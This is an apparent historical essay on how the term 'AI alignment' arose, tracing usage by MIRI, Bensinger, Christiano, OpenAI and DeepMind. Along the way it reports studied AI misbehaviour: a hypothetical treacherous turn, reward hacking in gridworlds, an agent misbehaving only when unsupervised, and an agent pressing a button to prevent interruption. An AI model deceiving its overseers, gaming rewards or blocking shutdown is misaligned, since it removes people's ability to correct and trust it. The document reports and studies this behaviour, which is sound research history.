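Yudkowsky returned to human happiness with a story about an AI that maximises smiles. It starts by making people happy. When it becomes more intelligent, it proposes to inject them with heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then finds a way to make brains produce their own opiates, realises that the programmers would object, and behaves reassuringly until it is too powerful to stop. Bostrom called this kind of deception the "treacherous turn", and Yudkowsky now presented it as a problem of alignment.

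He compared the work to building rockets, which come under great stress, and space probes, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. He still used the old name at one point, when he asked the audience, "How do you build a friendly AI?"

### The two strawberries

MIRI also used a harder version of the strawberry task. An AI has to put on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond current technology, so the AI has to be very capable. If it makes the strawberries rather than something else, its builders have succeeded in directing it. If it then stops without causing anything disruptive, it either is corrigible or has a very good sense of what people mean by doing nothing.

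This version comes from later accounts, including Bensinger's. Yudkowsky's May 2016 abstract had only one strawberry and no copying, but the idea behind this version does appear in documents from the time. *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which announced a shorter talk at New York University that October, listed "simple tasks" alongside values as things it might be hard to point an AI at.

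Bensinger explained the task as a reaction against MIRI's earlier hope of building an AI that would implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under this proposal of Yudkowsky's, a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then combine their wishes fairly. That raises hard questions in moral philosophy, such as how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. According to Bensinger, the rise of deep learning persuaded MIRI that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to settle these questions in time. It kept CEV as a long-term goal, but thought the first powerful AI should do something much more limited, which MIRI called a "pivotal act", to stop other AIs from destroying the world.

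The strawberry task was a stand-in for a pivotal act. It has the same technical difficulties, but judging whether there are two matching strawberries on a plate doesn't require a theory of justice. Bensinger wrote that MIRI wanted an example that seemed "almost comically simple" and left out the philosophy. MIRI had explained its thinking about pivotal acts on Arbital, but he regretted that it had not tried very hard to spread that thinking, because many people then supported alignment research without a clear idea of what it was supposed to achieve.

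One commenter found the task confusing because the atoms in a new strawberry have to come from somewhere, so the AI cannot avoid changing other things, and because "identical at the cellular level" is not a precise scientific standard. The first objection holds against the wording "do nothing else", but Bensinger's version only rules out effects that are weird or disruptive. Even so, someone has to decide which effects count as disruptive, and this depends on what people care about, so the task still needs some account of human values even though it avoids most of moral philosophy.

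### Why MIRI chose the word

Bensinger's main explanation is that MIRI wanted "a term that sounded more neutral" than "Friendly AI". He wrote that MIRI had always meant Friendly AI research to include the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe, but the word "Friendly" made it sound as if the research was only about giving a machine good values. His account of the original meaning is plausible, since the 2001 definition concerned a machine's actions and did not mention its values.

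He gave a similar reason for leaving out "value" after Russell had proposed the word, saying that MIRI did not want people to mistake value learning for the whole alignment problem. The 2014 agenda fits this explanation, since value learning is only one of its six research topics and "value" does not appear in its title. MIRI's later usage is harder to reconcile with it. The title announced in May 2016 began with "value alignment", and the index to Arbital's *AI alignment* lists pages called "Researchers in value alignment theory" and "Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)". If MIRI decided in 2014 to avoid "value", it did not do so consistently for at least another year and a half.

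Bensinger's accounts also differ on how much "alignment" should cover. In one, he said that MIRI's alignment problem included boxing. In another, he said he would not necessarily count isolating an AI from outside networks as alignment research, because that concerns the AI's surroundings, not its design. He did count making an AI too socially inept to deceive its operators, even if it still wanted to.

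The last reason, from a message that Paul Christiano quoted in 2018, is that Bensinger wanted a name that "keeps the focus on system design and engineering". He did not want researchers to feel that they had to debate "bad actors and inter-group dynamics" or "garden-variety machine ethics and moral philosophy", which he thought could take over a discussion. He rejected "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" partly because people often used those terms to include the risk of misuse.

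Christiano quoted the message to disagree with it. He argued that Arbital's definition fails Bensinger's test, because working out what makes an outcome good is moral philosophy, and anyone who thinks their work leads to good outcomes can call it alignment. This is a strong objection to the definition but a weaker one to Bensinger's explanation of the word, since MIRI could have chosen "alignment" for its engineering sound and then defined it too broadly. The examples of the cauldron, the rockets and the suspend button suggest that Yudkowsky, at least, was trying to keep the subject technical in 2016. Christiano acknowledged that Bensinger may have been writing off the cuff and not speaking for MIRI.

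"The control problem" has only a small part in this history, because MIRI declined to adopt Bostrom's rival term for its own work. The term its writers replaced in their drafts was "Friendly AI". Bensinger recalled that MIRI disliked "the control problem", and Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that it could sound adversarial. Arbital's index still calls Bostrom's book the best book-length introduction to "AI alignment theory".

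Soares's doubts about Bensinger's longer account cover the search for a new name, the dislike of "control" and the move away from CEV. He did not say which parts were wrong, and he said "maybe it's better than nothing". His doubts carry some weight because he was the first author of the agenda in which MIRI introduced the word "alignment". They do not affect the dates of the drafts, which Bensinger gave separately, or the wording of the published agendas.

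## Paul Christiano's change from "AI control" to "AI alignment"

Paul Christiano followed Bostrom in calling his subject "AI control" until 2017. That year Rob Bensinger of MIRI emailed about a dozen people to propose "AI alignment" as the common name, and Christiano adopted it. In April 2018 Christiano published a definition of alignment that was narrower than both Bostrom's control problem and Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital.

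Christiano's blog posts show how he used the terms before the change. The main evidence about the emails is what he wrote about them, starting about a year later.

### "AI control" on the blog

In February 2016, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* described the blog as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Its list of posts includes "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem" and "Scalable AI control", so Christiano was already using both "safety" and "control".

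In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano defined AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want "to the best of their abilities". He also defined it more precisely as the problem of minimizing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values.

A gap could open because some objectives are easier to give a machine than others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward, so the method suits any objective that an engineer can turn into a reward signal. If engineers can't do that with human values, they may train their best systems on a rough substitute.

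Christiano gave the example of a party-planning system whose user presses a button to reward it when she likes a plan. This works while the system is weak. Once it plans better than she does, she can no longer judge its plans properly, and it learns to plan parties that look good to her, whether or not they are good. It also pursues only the reward, so it may deceive or threaten her to get it. If its own income depended on the party, the system would have neither problem, because it would use all its skill to make the party as profitable as possible.

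Christiano called a method of control "scalable" if it keeps working as AI systems improve. A method could still be scalable even if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or needed a fixed amount of work for each new problem. The reward button was not scalable, because somebody would have to keep inventing fixes as the system became smarter.

A car that learns by copying a human driver also fails this test. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, even when they expect the car in front to brake. The car will copy that delay, however much its learning improves. It may drive acceptably, but it will fall behind cars trained directly to drive safely and quickly. Christiano's "AI control" therefore required good performance as well as good behaviour, while Bostrom's control problem did not include the performance requirement.

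Christiano also did not restrict AI control to superintelligence. He thought people would probably accept "scalable AI control" more readily than "the superintelligence control problem".

He admitted that his definition had a weakness. Human values may be harder to satisfy than some others, which would leave a gap even if engineers did everything right. He proposed measuring the gap on subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. He thought closing the gap there would prevent most catastrophes, since most come from AI systems failing to pursue such subgoals on people's behalf.

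Christiano was fairly optimistic. He guessed that doing nothing would be enough, because people would learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does anything. He still wanted to study the less favourable possibilities. Probably in 2015 or 2016, he compared himself to an engineer designing safety features for a 2018 car, who would not stop work just because the finished car was bound to be safe.

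One of the research projects Christiano considered was close to what Russell's group called value alignment. It was a game between two AI systems, one that has a goal but has trouble communicating it, and a much more powerful assistant. The designer has to find a way for them to work together. Christiano saw several problems with this, including that the first system might pass its reward signal to the assistant, which a human cannot do. Russell's colleagues studied a similar game with a human and a robot, so researchers were using both "control" and "alignment" for much the same work.

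### Safety, control and alignment in November 2016

On 19 November 2016 Christiano published a post about the difference between the terms. Christiano (2016), in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, treated them as increasingly specific:

- AI safety is the widest and includes the other two.
- AI control is making sure that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing".
- Value alignment is understanding how to build AI systems that share human preferences.

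The quotation about control comes from a short history of the term by the LessWrong user davidad, written in reply to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. An AI-generated abstract of Christiano's post instead describes AI control as ensuring that systems attempt to do the right thing. These definitions are not equivalent, since an AI in a sealed box may not intend to do the right thing even though it does not competently pursue the wrong one. The quotation better reflects what Christiano meant, and it allows for boxing and other forms of capability control.

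In this post, Christiano's idea of value alignment was close to Russell's, and he later recalled that he had first encountered the word "alignment" in Russell's phrase. In 2018 he added that his old use of "the alignment problem" had included efforts to clarify what people value. He would presumably have considered a robot controlled, but not value-aligned, if it reliably did what its owner asked but had no preferences like hers.

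Christiano still called his own subject "control". In *My recent posts*, a roundup from about the same time, he wrote that he was "continuing to write about AI control". One post he listed was "Prosaic AI control", in which he argued that researchers should start with the case where AI involves no "unknown unknowns".

Many of these posts now appear under the blog's later name, which can mislead anyone trying to date the change. For example, Christiano (2016) argued in *Handling destructive technology* that solving AI control would only postpone the need for global coordination but was worth doing anyway. An online bibliography gives the post's source as "AI Alignment, November 14, 2016", although the blog was still about "AI control" that month. It does the same with his post on the three terms, in which he was trying to keep "alignment" separate from "control". These listings make the blog's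 change of name look several months earlier than it was.

The distinction did not settle how other people used the words. In the comments on *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, an EA Forum post from 2017 or later, one participant suggested "Artificial Intelligence Motivation" as a name for both "the alignment problem and the control problem". Another replied that this was close to an older debate about "safety", "control" and "alignment". He thought that debate was over, but he had not taken part in it and had trouble finding anything about it.

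### The email thread of 2017

Christiano described the emails in at least three online comments. He wrote the first around the time of his April 2018 post, a second later that year, and a third in about 2023. The accounts agree on the main points, and the earliest is the most detailed.

According to that account, Bensinger wrote to a dozen people who often used the term "AI alignment". He suggested that they treat it as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", since this was "already more or less how the terms are most commonly used". He later explained that he meant only the second principal-agent problem, the one between people and the AI they build.

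Bensinger's first wording was ambiguous because Bostrom had once counted conflicts among the people running a project as part of the control problem. The clarification excluded such conflicts. It also suited Christiano, who said he had been using "the control problem" to mean the conflict with the machine all along.

Bensinger was only partly right about common usage. The people he wrote to already used the word often, so their agreement does not show that anyone else used it his way. Christiano had given "alignment" a narrower meaning a few months earlier, and Yudkowsky's Arbital page gave it a broader one.

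Christiano's reasons for switching had little to do with research. Several people had told him they disliked "the control problem", and he sympathised. Bensinger objected to "control" and wanted a name that kept attention on engineering. Christiano wrote that he had no strong feelings about terminology and followed the consensus on the thread. In a later comment, he said he had been "happily using" his old term until Bensinger suggested that he stop.

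Christiano also moved the blog from ai-control.com to ai-alignment.com, a change he dated to 2017. In a later argument about who had used "alignment" first, another participant said that nobody had registered the new domain before that year. Davidad's history puts the renaming between 2016 and 2018.

### The definition of April 2018

Christiano set out his new usage in a post on 7 April 2018, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". He wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem, in this sense, is how to make a powerful AI that meets this condition.

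Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or not realise that H would mind. He counted all of these as mistakes an aligned assistant could make, because his definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability.

The word "trying" makes the 2018 definition different from his earlier definition of AI control. The car that copies a human driver's reactions was a failure of scalable control because it drove less well than it could have. By the 2018 definition, its slow braking is a lack of ability, and the car might still be aligned. In his comment of about 2023, Christiano said that by "AI control" he had meant getting an AI "to try to do what you want it to do". That fairly summarizes part of what he wrote on the blog, but leaves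 out the requirement that a controlled AI should perform about as well as an uncontrolled one.

Christiano's main example was an assistant who thinks H likes apples, and so goes to the shop and buys some. In fact H prefers oranges. Whether the assistant was trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads "what H wants", and philosophers have names for the two readings:

- On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase works as a description. The assistant is trying to do whatever fits the description "what H wants", and has made a mistake about what that is.
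- On the *de re* reading, the phrase picks out the thing that H actually wants, which is oranges. The assistant is trying to buy apples, so he is not trying to do that.

Christiano meant the *de dicto* reading, so the assistant is aligned. An assistant who knew that H preferred oranges but bought apples because the shop paid him a commission would not be aligned. Both assistants buy apples, so the purchase alone does not show which of them is aligned.

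He thought the *de re* reading was defensible too, but liked it less because it brings in many other problems. To satisfy it, an AI would have to be right about what H wants, which may involve difficult questions of psychology and morality. In the post, Christiano called many of those questions much less urgent and said they would probably need different techniques. Later in 2018 he took this back, saying he should not have used a definition to suggest which research mattered more, but he still wanted a separate word for the problem of motives.

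Years later, Christiano applied the same distinction to GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. He said he would use "alignment" for training a model to follow instructions it already understood. He considered teaching the model to understand instructions better an improvement in its capabilities, though he acknowledged that some people would call that alignment too.

An aligned AI should also try to do what H wants when it decides whether to ask questions. Before buying the fruit, the assistant should consider how much the choice matters, how confident he is, and how much an interruption would annoy H. He can get this wrong too, and fail to ask when he should.

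An aligned AI could still make very serious mistakes. Christiano's list of possible mistakes includes trying to build another aligned AI and accidentally building an unaligned one. Solving the alignment problem as he defined it would therefore not guarantee safety. In another comment, he put the problem of making an AI competent enough to avoid particular kinds of mistake under "AI safety", which he had already treated as the broadest term in 2016.

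Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is not clear what it means for a machine to try to do something. He thought it was probably wrong to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever objective it was trained on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He considered "what H wants" even more problematic, and treated working out what the phrase means, well enough to guide a machine, as part of the alignment problem. The definition may not apply to a very weak system, such as an assistant that cannot recognise H or communicate with H.

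### Mistakes that Christiano did not count

Around the time of the post, Bensinger himself defined the problem as building AI that people can count on to carry out their wishes, even if it is far more capable than they are. He said this was roughly the definition used by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He added that he mainly wanted people to be able to use such systems for at least some ambitious purposes without accidentally causing something terrible by the operators' own standards.

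This is a demand about results, so an AI with excellent motives could fail it by making a catastrophic mistake. Christiano asked Bensinger about seven possible failures to see where they disagreed. In one, somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world, and the AI gives in, though its operators would on reflection have wanted it to refuse. In another, an AI that is properly unsure about the nature of consciousness is under competitive pressure and runs simulations that turn out to involve a terrible amount of suffering.

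Christiano considered none of the seven an alignment problem, since people would face them whether or not they built AI. He compared them to proving that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An AI may well find the proof, but that would not make P ≠ NP an alignment problem.

Another participant had counted all seven as alignment failures. He expected an AI trying to do the right thing to make some mistake of this kind by default, and to be safe only if it knew to consult its operators first. Christiano replied that knowing when to ask was the easier part, because an AI needs great sophistication to work out which binding agreements are good but very little to notice that permanently restricting all its future behaviour is a big decision. His reply is persuasive for agreements like that one, but less so when there is no time to ask or when the operators would make the same mistake.

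### Alignment as one approach to the control problem

Christiano continued to use Bostrom's term, "the control problem", after he adopted "alignment". In a postscript to the April 2018 post, he described the control problem as coping with the possibility that an AI's preferences will differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to this problem, in which the difference is prevented from arising. The term does not cover putting the AI "in a really secure box so it can't cause any trouble". He thought there was a "tentative consensus" in favour of the alignment approach.

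Control was therefore still the wider term, as it had been in November 2016, but the meaning of "alignment" had changed. In 2016 an aligned AI had to share human preferences, while by 2018 it only had to be trying to do what its operator wanted, which was most of what Christiano had previously called control. His change of name partly replaced one word with another and partly narrowed the subject, mainly by leaving out boxing.

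Bensinger probably did not intend the narrowing. He had proposed a synonym, and Bostrom's methods for dealing with the machine include boxing. Later in 2018 Christiano wrote, "I think I misunderstood what Rob intended in that discussion". Christiano had meant his definition to agree with Bensinger's, reasoning that an agent trying to do what the principal wants has no conflict of interest with the principal. He said his version was narrower mainly because it excluded things like boxing.

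Christiano also reported a compromise definition, which included boxing again. Under it, the problem was to cope with an AI that is not trying to do what people want, "either by aligning incentives or by mitigating the effects of misalignment". The date of the compromise is uncertain, since one of his comments seems to place it in the 2017 emails, while another describes a very similar agreement in a thread that followed a LessWrong discussion in April 2018. The participants decided not to worry much about the difference between this definition and Christiano's, because in practice both covered basically the same problems. That was reasonable for people who were all working on an AI's motives, but designing a secure box counted as alignment research only under the compromise.

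Christiano did not always use the narrow sense. His undated notice about research funding, *AI alignment topics*, defined AI alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". This is much closer to MIRI's 2014 definition and does not mention operators or what the AI is trying to do. He may have wanted to avoid discouraging applicants, but the notice is evidence against his later statement that he had tried to use the term consistently since 2017.

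Christiano did not keep to the compromise either. Wei Dai, who had objected that other people were already using "AI alignment" more broadly, later recalled that Christiano switched to "intent alignment" for the narrow sense after their discussion. Christiano was using both terms in December 2021, when Daniel Filan asked him on a podcast what alignment was. He answered that "a little bit more specifically, we could say intent alignment", by which he meant that an AI is trying to do what people want it to do (AXRP, 2021).

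## Machine learning and the word "alignment" at OpenAI and DeepMind

Christiano was working at OpenAI when he published his definition of alignment in April 2018. By the end of that year, OpenAI and DeepMind had each published a paper about how to align AI systems. One explanation is that the word suited machine learning better than "the control problem" did. The argument goes like this:

1. Bostrom defined the control problem only for superintelligence, so by his definition nobody had a system to experiment on.
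2. A system trained by machine learning can already pursue something other than what its designers intended.
3. A word for the match between a system's objective and its designers' intention therefore gave researchers something to study straight away.

In about 2023, Christiano wrote in an online comment that, under Bostrom's usage, which concerned superintelligence, one could reasonably say that "there is no control problem for modern AI". But he was arguing about what "alignment" should mean, not explaining why people had changed terms.

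### The boat that circled for points

In the 2016 blog post "Faulty reward functions in the wild", Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a simple case of a trained system going wrong. An AI agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, includes a smaller version that makes the fault easy to see. The boat moves around a track on a grid and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also collect 3 points on every second move by stepping on and off the same arrow tile, without going around the track. Over an episode of 100 moves, this earns 150 points, before a deduction of 1 point per move. Completing laps earns no more than that.

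The boat fits the argument because its objective clearly fails to match its programmers' intention, but it poses no control problem in Bostrom's sense. They can switch it off and correct the reward whenever they like. However, the mismatch could be described without the word "alignment". Clark and Amodei called it a faulty reward function, and Leike and colleagues called it reward gaming.

### "Accidents" in 2016

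In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (June 2016) argued for discussing AI risk in the terms of machine learning, but they used the word "accidents". They defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour caused by a badly designed AI system. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, then a separate laboratory from DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI.

They complained that public discussion had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, and cited Bostrom's book as an example. Such cases were unnecessary, they thought, and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They preferred to talk about "practical (though often quite general) issues with modern ML techniques". They listed five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

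- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, although it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out ways of mopping, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
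- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in one kind of building, and its habits are dangerous in another.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, so they are close to what Russell called value alignment. But a robot with exactly the right objective could still put a mop in an electrical socket because it has not yet learned what will happen. "Accidents" therefore included more than mismatches between objective and intention. Amodei and colleagues treated privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse as related but separate subjects, so the term was narrower than what some people meant by "safety".

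"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not use the word "alignment", although MIRI had announced its machine learning agenda under that name a month earlier. The paper describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own approach. It also cites Christiano's blog, which was still called "AI Control", and proposes Bostrom's tripwires, under the same name, as one defence against reward hacking.

Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with a search algorithm that was meant to design a different circuit but produced a radio. Soares and Fallenstein had already used this example in MIRI's 2014 agenda to explain why aligned systems need reliable designs, so it could support either group's vocabulary.

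### The preference experiment of 2017

OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on a way to give a system an objective that nobody can write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. An engineer would have to express "a well-scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough attempt may reward the wrong behavior. People can't always demonstrate the task instead, because some robots have many joints and bodies nothing like a person's. Having a person score everything the robot does is impractical, because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice.

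Their solution was to have a person judge a small sample of the behaviour, and to train a second system to predict those judgments:

1. The agent acts in its environment. At first it acts more or less at random.
2. The program picks two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The program discards the pairs she cannot compare.
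4. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain her choices.
5. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process continues.

The reward predictor has to turn choices between clips into numbers. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then taken to be:

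P = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, about 73% if the first is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Training penalises the predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it gave the first clip 73%, the penalty is about 0.31 when the person chooses that clip and about 1.31 when they choose the other, so a surprising choice changes the predictor more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95% and reduces the effect of a careless answer.

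They normally trained three predictors and asked the person about the pairs for which the three predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

#### What the agents learned

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one that could see the real reward. Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

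Seven Atari video games were harder, and results varied even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because such short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score. The standard agent had little to learn from because it rarely overtook another car by chance, while the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

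Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher real reward. Human answers were usually about as useful as the program's, or slightly less so. This comparison is rough, because each result with human judges comes from a single run, while the program's results are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers did the judging.

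The more interesting tests used tasks that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. In Enduro, an agent learned from 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the tests do not show that an untrained person could teach the same behaviors.

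A learned reward can still be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the real reward. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is much like the boat's behaviour, except that the faulty reward was learned instead of written by a person. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could mark down the new behaviour when it appeared.

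#### What the researchers called it

The experiment gave alignment researchers a working method. A designer who cannot specify an intention may still recognise behaviour that satisfies it, and a machine can learn from that judgement. In 2017, however, Christiano and colleagues wrote mainly about goals, preferences and reward functions. They mentioned concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" once, in the introduction, but did not present their method as a solution to "the alignment problem". They also noted that their work could count as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human-robot game devised by Russell's group, with the human limited to stating preferences.

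Human-feedback training later became closely associated with the word "alignment". *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes it as a way to fine-tune a language model "to align with these preferences". Readers who know the 2017 experiment from such descriptions may assume that the original paper also called it alignment.

### Specification and robustness

In November 2017 DeepMind was still using "safety" for problems that other people called alignment. "AI Safety Gridworlds", by Leike and colleagues, presents nine environments, including the boat race, on grids no larger than ten squares by ten. Each environment has two scoring rules, a reward function, *R*, which the agent observes, and a performance function, *R*\*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want.

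Leike and colleagues used the two functions to divide AI safety problems into two kinds. If *R* and *R*\* differ, it is a specification problem, because the designers have asked for the wrong thing. In the boat race, for example, *R* counts arrow tiles and *R*\* counts progress around the track. If the two functions are the same, it is a robustness problem, because the agent has the right objective but may fail to achieve it.

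"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, after training each for a million steps on each environment. Both learned to cheat in the boat race. In another environment, the agent has to water tomatoes, but it earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. Both algorithms learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made all the tomatoes look watered.

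In the robustness failures, by contrast, the reward was correct, but the agents had not learned to cope with a different map. Both algorithms learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the experimenters then moved the bridge by one square, the agents sometimes ran straight into the lava. Their average scores on the new map were −72.5 and −78.5, although reaching the goal was worth 50.

The specification results are less surprising than they sound, because neither algorithm had any way to learn *R*\*. Leike and colleagues admitted that the test could seem unfair, but their purpose was to give researchers simple cases on which to try remedies.

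Leike and colleagues also argued that specification should probably have priority. An agent has a reason to become robust if doing so earns it more reward, but it has no reason to correct a faulty reward. This is a good argument for working on what Russell called value alignment, though the body of the paper doesn't use the word "alignment".

Some of the environments came directly from the debate about superintelligence. In one, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is away. The designers want the agent never to take the shortcut, but both algorithms learned to take it whenever the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compared the problem to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The comparison is loose, since the agent had experienced both conditions many times and was not hiding a plan. In another environment, A2C learned to press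 a button that stopped people from interrupting it, the behaviour that worried Yudkowsky in his suspend-button example.

These environments weaken the claim that researchers needed a new word before they could do experiments. In 2017 they could already study small versions of Bostrom's problems under the name "safety". The newer vocabulary appeared in later descriptions of the same work. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts the gridworlds for language models, describes the specification problems as tests of whether the reward "aligns with the designer's true intent".

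### "Alignment" at OpenAI in 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) clearly shows OpenAI's change of vocabulary. The paper kept "safety" in its title but discussed "alignment" throughout. It described aligning an agent's actions with human values and preferences as a key challenge in keeping advanced AI safe, so alignment was one part of safety, as it had been for Christiano in 2016. This definition concerns what the agent does, whereas Christiano's definition from April 2018 concerns what the agent is trying to do.

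They applied the word even to ordinary systems. When a program learns to classify images by copying human labels, they wrote, alignment with human preferences is "implicit in existing ML approaches". Teaching a robot to do a backflip is harder, because a person cannot demonstrate the movement with the robot's joints. She can still judge the result, so the 2017 method helps. For some tasks a person cannot even judge the result, because an answer may contain a mistake too subtle for her to find.

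This is some of the best evidence for the machine learning argument. Irving and colleagues put image classifiers and machines far more capable than people on a single scale of difficulty, and used "alignment" for the task at every point on it. "The control problem" would have needed a new definition to cover the whole scale.

Irving and colleagues also called alignment "a training-time problem", because a system's behaviour and incentives are hard to repair once training has gone wrong. Bostrom had similarly wanted a method of control in place before a system became superintelligent. They adapted his warning to say that engineers should do this work during training.

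#### Debate as a way to judge difficult answers

They proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

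Counting prime numbers shows how a judge could check an answer she could not work out herself. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 1,024 whole numbers, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob identifies one that is. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After ten divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

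In theory, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems.

Their experiment was much simpler. The systems debated which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing individual pixels, and the judge was a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that competing systems can select useful evidence for a weak judge, but the experiment did not test whether people can follow a debate in words, or whether lies are harder to defend when the evidence is less clear than a pixel.

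Researchers have continued to use both "alignment" and "safety" when writing about debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that a system trained by debate will not take actions that could lead to extreme harm, even though it is able to. In the term "alignment safety case", alignment is the means and safety is the conclusion.

### DeepMind's "agent alignment problem"

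In November 2018, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defined "the agent alignment problem" as the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?"

They also defined the problem more formally. At each step an agent takes an action and receives an observation, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The user can communicate with the agent, but the definition doesn't specify how. A policy solves the problem if it makes the agent behave as the user intends. Two users may want different things in the same environment, so nobody can find the solution by examining the environment alone.

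The definition covers one agent and one user. Leike and colleagues explicitly left out the questions of whose preferences an agent should serve, how to combine the preferences of several people, and when an agent should disobey. They considered these questions important, but thought their technical approach would work whatever the answers were, as long as people could supply enough feedback.

That approach was a more ambitious form of the 2017 experiment. A reward model learns from the user's feedback, and at the same time the agent learns to maximise the reward that the model predicts. It depends on two assumptions:

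- A machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues thought this reasonable because machines had already learned other fuzzy concepts from examples, such as the difference between a cat and a dog.
- For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving it, but it may hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

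When a task becomes too complex for the user to judge, she could use agents she has already trained to help her evaluate the next agent. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward modelling, but did not promise that it would work.

DeepMind's researchers wanted a solution that would still work for agents with superhuman abilities and cost no more than training an unaligned agent. Christiano had asked for almost the same things two or three years earlier under the heading "scalable AI control", so in this respect DeepMind was continuing work once called control.

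#### Misaligned objectives in everyday use

Leike and colleagues came close to stating the machine learning argument. "Misaligned objectives are currently in common usage in machine learning", they wrote, and gave the example of BLEU, a score for the accuracy of machine translation. BLEU is only a rough guide to quality, and a system that optimises it directly can produce poor translations. Machine learning researchers would recognise this example, which doesn't involve superintelligence or even an agent acting in the world.

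They also gave a practical reason for working on alignment, treating it as partly a matter of making useful products. Games come with a score, but tasks like answering email or running a business do not, so using reinforcement learning for them requires a way to convey what the user intends.

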